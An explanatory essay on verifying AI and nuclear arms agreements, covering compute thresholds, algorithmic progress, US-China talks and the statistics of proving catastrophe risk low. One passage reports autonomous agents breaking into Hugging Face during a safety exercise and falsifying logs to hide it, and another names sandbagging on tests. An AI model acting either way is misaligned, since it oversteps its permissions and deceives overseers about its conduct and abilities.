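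Until the technical tools are ready, governments could rely on more intrusive methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical inspections of data centers can often substitute for missing technology. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), the blogger David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centers. Better tools would allow them to reopen.

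Counting the chips would also be difficult. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026 came from data centers abroad. ChinaTalk's April estimate was more than a third, though the two differ partly because the later one uses a new estimation model. Inspectors with access to the data centers would get more accurate counts, but outside estimates this uncertain would be a poor starting point for checking a government's declaration.

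### How better algorithms weaken a computing limit

A fixed limit on training computation becomes less strict as algorithms improve, because developers can get the same capability from less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95 percent range of about five to 14 months. The table applies these rates to MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

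| Computation needed halves every | What a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match after five years, in FLOP today | Time until it matches 10²⁶ FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 4 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 years |
| 8 months | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 4.4 years |
| 14 months | 2 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 years |

Regulators already use thresholds near 10²⁶ FLOP to identify the most powerful models. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports such thresholds in South Korean and Chinese frameworks, and describes a proposal for an international threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that governments would review as algorithms improve. At the middle estimate, MIRI's strict ban would within five years permit models as capable as those that the South Korean and Chinese frameworks now single out.

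The estimates in the table vary widely and may not apply to small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that much of the measured gain came from methods that help most at large scale, and that small models improved far more slowly. If so, a low limit weakens more slowly than a high one.

The coalition could lower its limit to compensate, and Scher and colleagues say that it could change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect. But at the middle estimate, the limit would have to fall about 180-fold in five years, to below the level at which MIRI's draft now requires any monitoring. Detection would also get harder, because a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would by then need only about 55, and inspectors who can find a warehouse full of chips may overlook a single room of them. The RAND working paper considers only projects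 that use thousands of chips for several months.

MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that would make AI algorithms much better. This addresses the cause of the problem, but it is harder to verify than a limit on computing. Large training runs need chips, electricity and buildings, whereas a few researchers can develop an idea with far less equipment. The draft relies on legal prohibitions and several kinds of verification to stop such research. If the research ban failed, the computing limit would gradually fail too, even if inspections were perfect.

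### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Governments are far from adopting such a system. At a White House meeting in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel to alert each other to serious AI incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the channel was not yet working by mid-November.

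Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI, according to Bessent's account in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how this will work. Compliance would also be hard to inspect, since Harack and colleagues rate AI-enabled weapons among the hardest things to verify.

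On the same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to ABP Live's *APEC Summit*. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time. They note that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, so Washington may lack the information it would need to share with Beijing.

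Researchers have gone further than their governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint study published in November by Chinese and Western authors, describes three ways to verify commitments, through oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. According to the study, the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

Nuclear verification has meanwhile weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on February 5, 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START*. Its inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says Trump made no attempt to negotiate a successor and rejected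 Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's central limits.

The American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But *Trump, Xi, Putin Hold First Nuclear Summit Amid Global Tensions*, from the conservative American membership group AMAC, notes that they set no inspection requirements or timetable for negotiations. *From declaration to feasibility*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the United States and Russia still apply some Cold War measures to reduce nuclear risk, such as notifying each other of missile launches. It suggests all three countries could voluntarily observe the old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but warns that this could become unstable without formal verification.

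New START's inspections did not end because of a new way to cheat. In the race condition, a year without inspections counts as one in which the miss rate rises, and inspectors would have to offset that rise later.

### Whether AI helps inspectors or cheats more

AI might improve both detection and concealment, and the evidence for either is thin. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. The incident is a good reason not to trust records that a capable AI system could have altered. It does not show that AI can defeat inspectors, because no treaty was at stake and the attempt came to light. Known cases are also a misleading guide to how well concealment works, because successful concealment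 stays unknown.

Tests of AI models have a similar weakness. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could, among the open problems in evaluating models. An agreement that restricts models according to their measured abilities would depend on solving this problem.

AI could also make computing limits become less effective sooner. Scher and colleagues warn that AI systems may begin to automate AI research, with each generation speeding up work on the next. If this doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, MIRI's limit would permit the equivalent of a 10²⁶ FLOP run after about 2.2 years instead of 4.4.

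The case that inspectors can keep pace with new ways to cheat relies more on what AI might do than on what it has done. The IAEA has tested machine learning for reviewing surveillance footage. AI could also read every log and shipping record, while human inspectors can check only a sample. Using several AI systems would add less protection than if their errors were independent, since different language models often make the same mistakes.

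AI may contribute most to verification by checking secret material without revealing it. A government that would never show its military code to a rival's inspectors might let a computer examine it and report only whether the code broke the rules. Harack and colleagues propose running such checks privately in a data center that both sides have verified. If this worked, governments could accept inspections they now refuse, and inspectors could cover routes to cheating that they currently cannot see.

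Inspectors will probably be slower than cheats to benefit from AI. A cheat can use a new AI system as soon as it works, whereas rival governments must first agree that the inspectors' system is accurate and has no hidden flaws. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, the IAEA took six years to approve its new inspection protocol. If the computation needed for a given AI capability halves every eight months, it falls about 500-fold in six years.

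Negotiators could shorten the delay by letting a technical body change the thresholds and methods without a new treaty. Both governments would still have to trust each change, and the body could also use this power to relax the rules. A permanent automated enforcer would avoid that danger only if it could not adapt.

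## Whether anyone could know that the risk is low enough

Even if inspectors keep pace with new ways to cheat, governments could not tell from a century without a catastrophe whether the yearly risk is one in a thousand or one in a million, because such a century could easily happen at either rate. Humanity has almost no chance of lasting another 10,000 years at the first rate and a 99 percent chance at the second.

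### What a quiet record proves

After n years without a failure, the usual 95 percent upper bound on a constant yearly risk p is about 3/n. This bound is the largest p that would have given such a record at least a 5 percent chance. It solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The shortcut is called the rule of three, and it also applies to periods other than years.

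By the end of 2026, 81 years had passed since anyone used a nuclear weapon in war, which puts the upper bound on the yearly risk at about 3.7 percent. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, gives a bound of 4.4 percent for a general conventional war after 66 years without one, and points out that the record fits any rate from zero up to that bound. We therefore cannot tell from a short record whether the world is fairly safe or extremely safe.

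| Yearly risk to be demonstrated | Quiet years needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.05% (the invented regime) | 6,000 |
| 0.001% (about 0.1% a century) | 300,000 |

Demonstrating a risk of 0.1 percent a century would take 3,000 quiet centuries, which is roughly as long as our species has existed.

The absence of war between great powers illustrates the same limit. Over the last few centuries, such wars happened about twice a century. If the risk had stayed at 2 percent a year, the chance of 77 years without one, from 1945 to 2022, would be 0.98^77, or 21 percent, so the long peace would be lucky but not remarkable. Some scholars instead credit nuclear deterrence, trade or international institutions. If someone started with even odds between annual rates of 2 percent and 0.2 percent, those 77 years would move the odds to about four to one in favor of the lower rate. But if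 the choice were between 0.2 percent and 0.02 percent, the same 77 years would move even odds only to 1.15 to one.

The rule of three also assumes that the risk stayed constant and that someone would be alive to report a failure. The second assumption matters little for nuclear war, which many people would probably survive, but it matters for extinction. Every civilization that looks back finds that it has not gone extinct, however dangerous its past was. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence from survival.

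### The same limit in software

Engineers face this problem with computers that must almost never fail. Safety rules for airliners, for example, require less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what a test without failures is worth to an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is

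t₀/(t₀ + t).

An observer who has seen a thousand good hours should therefore give even odds to another thousand. Even odds of a billion more would require watching a billion first, which takes 114,000 years. By the same formula, 81 years without nuclear war imply only a 45 percent chance of another century without it.

An observer who starts with a favorable opinion gets a better answer, but mostly because of that opinion and not the evidence. In one of their examples, someone who wants to be confident, after a thousand hours of testing, that a system will typically run for a million hours without failing has to more or less believe it before the test begins. Most reasons for thinking that a well-designed treaty is safe also come from before the evidence. They may be good reasons, but a few quiet decades hardly test them.

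Testing many copies of a system at once saves time. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The first failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. An agreement between rival powers cannot be tested this way, because there is only one world to test it on.

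Finding and repairing faults does not remove the difficulty either. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a command and control system whose engineers fixed the program after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, and those that remain may cause failures only very rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

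In those data, the failure rate fell roughly as one over the square root of the testing time. A risk has to fall faster than 1/t for its total over all time to stay finite, so a verification regime that improved only through its own failures, at that rate, would be certain to fail catastrophically eventually. The data come from one program, but Littlewood and Strigini report the same diminishing returns throughout their work.

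They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures can show that it hasn't. Inspectors who revise their methods every few years to follow new technology would keep losing part of their track record. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the drafters of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, recommend statistical testing but recognize that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

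### When the calculation may be wrong

Since watching takes too long, designers calculate. They estimate how often each layer fails, multiply, and arrive at a tiny number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a figure of this kind is the chance of catastrophe if the argument behind it is watertight. The theory may be flawed, the model may leave something out, or somebody may have made a mistake in the arithmetic. The full risk is

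(chance the argument is sound × calculated risk) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed).

Suppose engineers calculate that a regime leaves a risk of one in a million per century. If there is a 1 percent chance that they overlooked something important, and the risk would then be 1 percent, the possibility of a mistake adds a risk of one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the risk they calculated.

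Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. Before it started up, some people feared that its collisions might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure that a long argument in physics is correct. Ord and colleagues conclude that the collider's risks are larger than the official estimates. The risks may still be small, because a disaster may be very unlikely even if the safety argument is flawed.

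That second factor is less comforting for an arms agreement, because we have good reason to think that rivalry without working safeguards is dangerous. It also changes how to read some earlier figures in this reference. For example, the archive with seven copies of a stored goal was given a one in 78 trillion chance of losing it within a million years. If there were even a one in 10,000 chance that the copies shared a weakness that would destroy them all in that time, the real chance of loss would be about one in 10,000.

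### How far present estimates differ

In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman (2020) estimates the yearly risk of major nuclear war at about 1 percent, after ruling out 10 percent and 0.1 percent. He rejects 10 percent because it would leave less than one chance in 500 of getting through the first 60 years of mutual deterrence. He considers 0.1 percent too low because present policies would then last about 1,000 years on average before such a war. In *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), he adds that a thousand years would probably bring ten crises like the Cuban missile crisis and a hundred lesser ones.

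The upper limit can be inferred directly from the record. The lower limit depends on how dangerous a crisis like Cuba is, and the people who managed that crisis disagreed. Kennedy thought the chance of war was at least one in three, but his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at one in 100. The chance of war in ten such crises is 98 percent if the chance in each is one in three, but below 10 percent if it is one in 100. In the second case, a rate of 0.1 percent a year looks possible.

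Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019) combines several kinds of evidence to estimate a yearly risk of about 1.1 percent for any nuclear war and 0.38 percent for one between the United States and Russia. It warns that these figures are deceptively precise. Some of the evidence behind them follows, with the events it concerns.

| Evidence | Event | Yearly chance |
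|---|---|---|
| 2005 survey of experts | Nuclear attack within ten years | 2.2% |
| One wartime use in 74 years | Nuclear war | 1.4% |
| Near misses | Accidental war between the US and Russia | 0.9% (range 0.02% to 7%) |
| 2018 superforecasts | Fatal nuclear attack by a state before 2021 | 0.4% |
| 2008 survey of experts | Nuclear war killing at least a million people | 0.39% |
| 2015 survey of experts | Nuclear exchange between the US and Russia | 0.24% |

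These estimates are closer together than one might expect, partly because most are medians, which hide the disagreement within each group. The range for accidental war shows that disagreement better, since its upper end is 350 times its lower end.

More recent work found far wider disagreement. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) describes three workshops in 2024 at which 36 forecasters, nuclear specialists and country experts judged hypothetical crises set in 2029. Each crisis began with 25 deaths, and the participants estimated how likely it was to escalate, step by step, to a nuclear attack on an American state. For one crisis with China, their estimates of that outcome differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Some of this difference means little, since anyone who answers one in ten billion or one in a quadrillion effectively means never. But even without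 the extreme answers, most estimates differed by many orders of magnitude, and expertise made no difference to how likely people thought escalation was.

The participants were also more certain than their discussions suggested. On average, each gave a single route to all-out war a probability of 70 to 75 percent, yet in every scenario the group picked at least five different routes. Forecasters normally learn how good their judgment is by checking many past predictions, but for nuclear war they have almost nothing to check.

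The internet pioneer Vinton Cerf, Hellman's partner in the 2021 exchange, thinks the numbers are unnecessary because people can twist them and "any positive risk of a global nuclear exchange is simply unacceptable." That argument may be the best way to persuade the public, but no agreement could meet its standard, and the standard gives governments no way to choose between two agreements that both leave some risk. Hellman observes that a measure that would be dangerous if the yearly risk were one in a million might be highly desirable if the risk were 1 percent.

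### Survival when nobody knows the rate

So far, the calculations of long-run survival have used a known risk. Suppose instead that the risk per century is constant but unknown, and that one's uncertainty about it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 percent. In this distribution low values are likelier than high ones, so there is a 63 percent chance that the true rate is below 1 percent and a 5 percent chance that it is above 3 percent. Averaging survival over all the possible rates gives the chance of lasting n centuries:

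1/(1 + 0.01n).

This is a case of Littlewood and Strigini's general formula, with the 1 percent mean as the observer's starting opinion.

| Centuries | Chance of survival if the rate is known to be 1% | If the rate is unknown with a mean of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | virtually 0 | 1.0% |

Uncertainty about the risk per century has little effect on the chance of surviving ten centuries but a large effect on the chance of surviving 1,000. A world with a risk of 1 percent or more per century is almost certain to end within 1,000 centuries, so almost all the chance of lasting that long comes from the possibility that the risk is much lower. At the start, there is less than a 10 percent chance that the risk is below 0.1 percent per century, but those cases account for two thirds of the chance of lasting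 1,000 centuries.

The expected length of the future grows as well. At a known risk of 1 percent per century, it is about 100 centuries. With the unknown rate, the expected number of centuries over the next billion years is about 1,150, and it grows without limit as the period gets longer. Uncertainty about risk can therefore make the future look more valuable and efforts to protect it more worthwhile.

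None of this makes anybody safer, because the chance of catastrophe in the coming century is still about 1 percent. If officials knew that the rate was 1 percent and then lost the records that proved it, they might calculate a far longer expected future, even though the inspections would be as good as before.

The calculation also fails to meet the condition for surviving forever. An observer who started with this opinion should lower the estimated risk as quiet centuries go by, because long survival is evidence of a low rate. But the estimate falls roughly as 1/t, which is just too slow for the sum of the risks over all centuries to be finite, and it takes about 900 quiet centuries to reach 0.1 percent. The estimate also falls because the observer has learned more, and the regime may not have improved.

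The result depends heavily on the lowest rates the observer considers possible. If the observer rules out rates below 0.5 percent a century, the chance of lasting 1,000 centuries is less than 1 percent, however they spread probability over higher rates. A record of 81 years cannot show whether the rate has such a minimum.

Critics of small-probability reasoning object to this step, arguing that assigning a probability to a very safe future is not evidence for it, and that anyone can make a project look worthwhile by assuming it has a small chance of an enormous payoff. They usually call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger demands money and promises an astronomically large reward. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues for taking the risk of an AI disaster seriously, replies that the probabilities people claim for such a disaster are far from tiny. It adds that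 risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested expert judgments, because doing nothing is also a choice.

How well that answer works here depends on the time span. Survival for 1,000 centuries depends mostly on a possibility with a probability of nearly 10 percent, which is not small. Survival for a million centuries depends on a roughly one in 10,000 chance that the rate is about 0.0001 percent a century or less. The critics' objection is much stronger there, since no experience bears on whether such a rate is possible. People who dismiss such rates altogether are also claiming more than they know. But the burden of proof falls mainly on people who want to treat the danger as over, because their case requires the rate to be low, not just uncertain.

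### What could be measured sooner

Catastrophes are too rare to count, but the errors that lead to them are more frequent. Staged violations can expose weaknesses that layers share, and they can also be used to measure the miss rate. If inspectors caught all 300 of 300 staged violations, the rule of three would put the miss rate below about 1 percent. Collecting that evidence would take 30 years at ten exercises a year, or 30,000 years from real attempts if they came once a century.

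Butler and Finelli found a similar shortcut for software that acts rarely. A control program that acts ten times a second would need over a million years of testing to meet their target. One that acts once a month could meet it in 16 days, if each test took a tenth of a second. They add that each test of such a system usually takes longer, and that somebody must also check whether each answer is right.

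Faster testing still leaves doubt about whether the tests can be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, find that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so confidence now depends more on whether the test is trustworthy. Staged violations, similarly, may not resemble what a determined government would do. Exercises with declared uranium, for example, would never have shown that the IAEA was missing Iraq's undeclared program. Exercises also measure only detection, not how often anyone will attempt a violation or whether governments will act when inspectors find one.

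Near misses are a second source of evidence. Rethink Priorities notes that many false alarms of nuclear attack ended in much the same way, when officers saw no other sign of an attack and dismissed the warning. People read such near misses in opposite ways, either as repeated luck or as evidence that the checks work.

In Lundgren's model, the estimated risk depends heavily on one incident. In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer at an early-warning bunker, reported an apparent attack by five American missiles as a false alarm, although he had no hard evidence that it was. Lundgren treats this as the only mishap that the system mistook for an attack. On his assumptions, the chance of nuclear war through a mishap during the Cold War was 34.9 percent, or 14.6 percent if the Petrov incident is left out. Leaving out the Soviet alarm over a NATO exercise later that year instead lowers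 the estimate only slightly, to 33.2 percent, because a near miss that ends well is evidence both of danger and of safeguards that worked. When Lundgren halved or doubled each of his main assumptions about crises and mishaps, the combined risk ranged from 7.3 to 91.2 percent.

Governments also hide their near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers forced Soviet submarines to the surface. Americans learned only forty years later that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes and that one captain had ordered his crew to ready theirs. An agreement that required the parties to report such events to each other would give them a better count of near misses, as long as it did not punish honest reporting.

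If the count were reliable, its trend could be more useful than its level. Suppose inspectors recorded 40 serious errors in one decade and 20 in the next. If nothing had improved, a fall that large would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred, whereas a fall from four errors to two would happen about a third of the time. Inspectors who also recorded minor errors would therefore detect a trend sooner, but only if minor and serious errors had the same causes.

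Measuring a decline in the risk still can't show that it will fall fast enough forever. The sum of the annual risks is finite if the risk falls as 1/t^1.1 but infinite if it falls as 1/t. Yet if both start at the same level in year 1, the first is only about 37 percent lower in year 100. Inspectors would need dozens of errors in the later decades to tell the two apart, and a regime that was working well would have very few by then.
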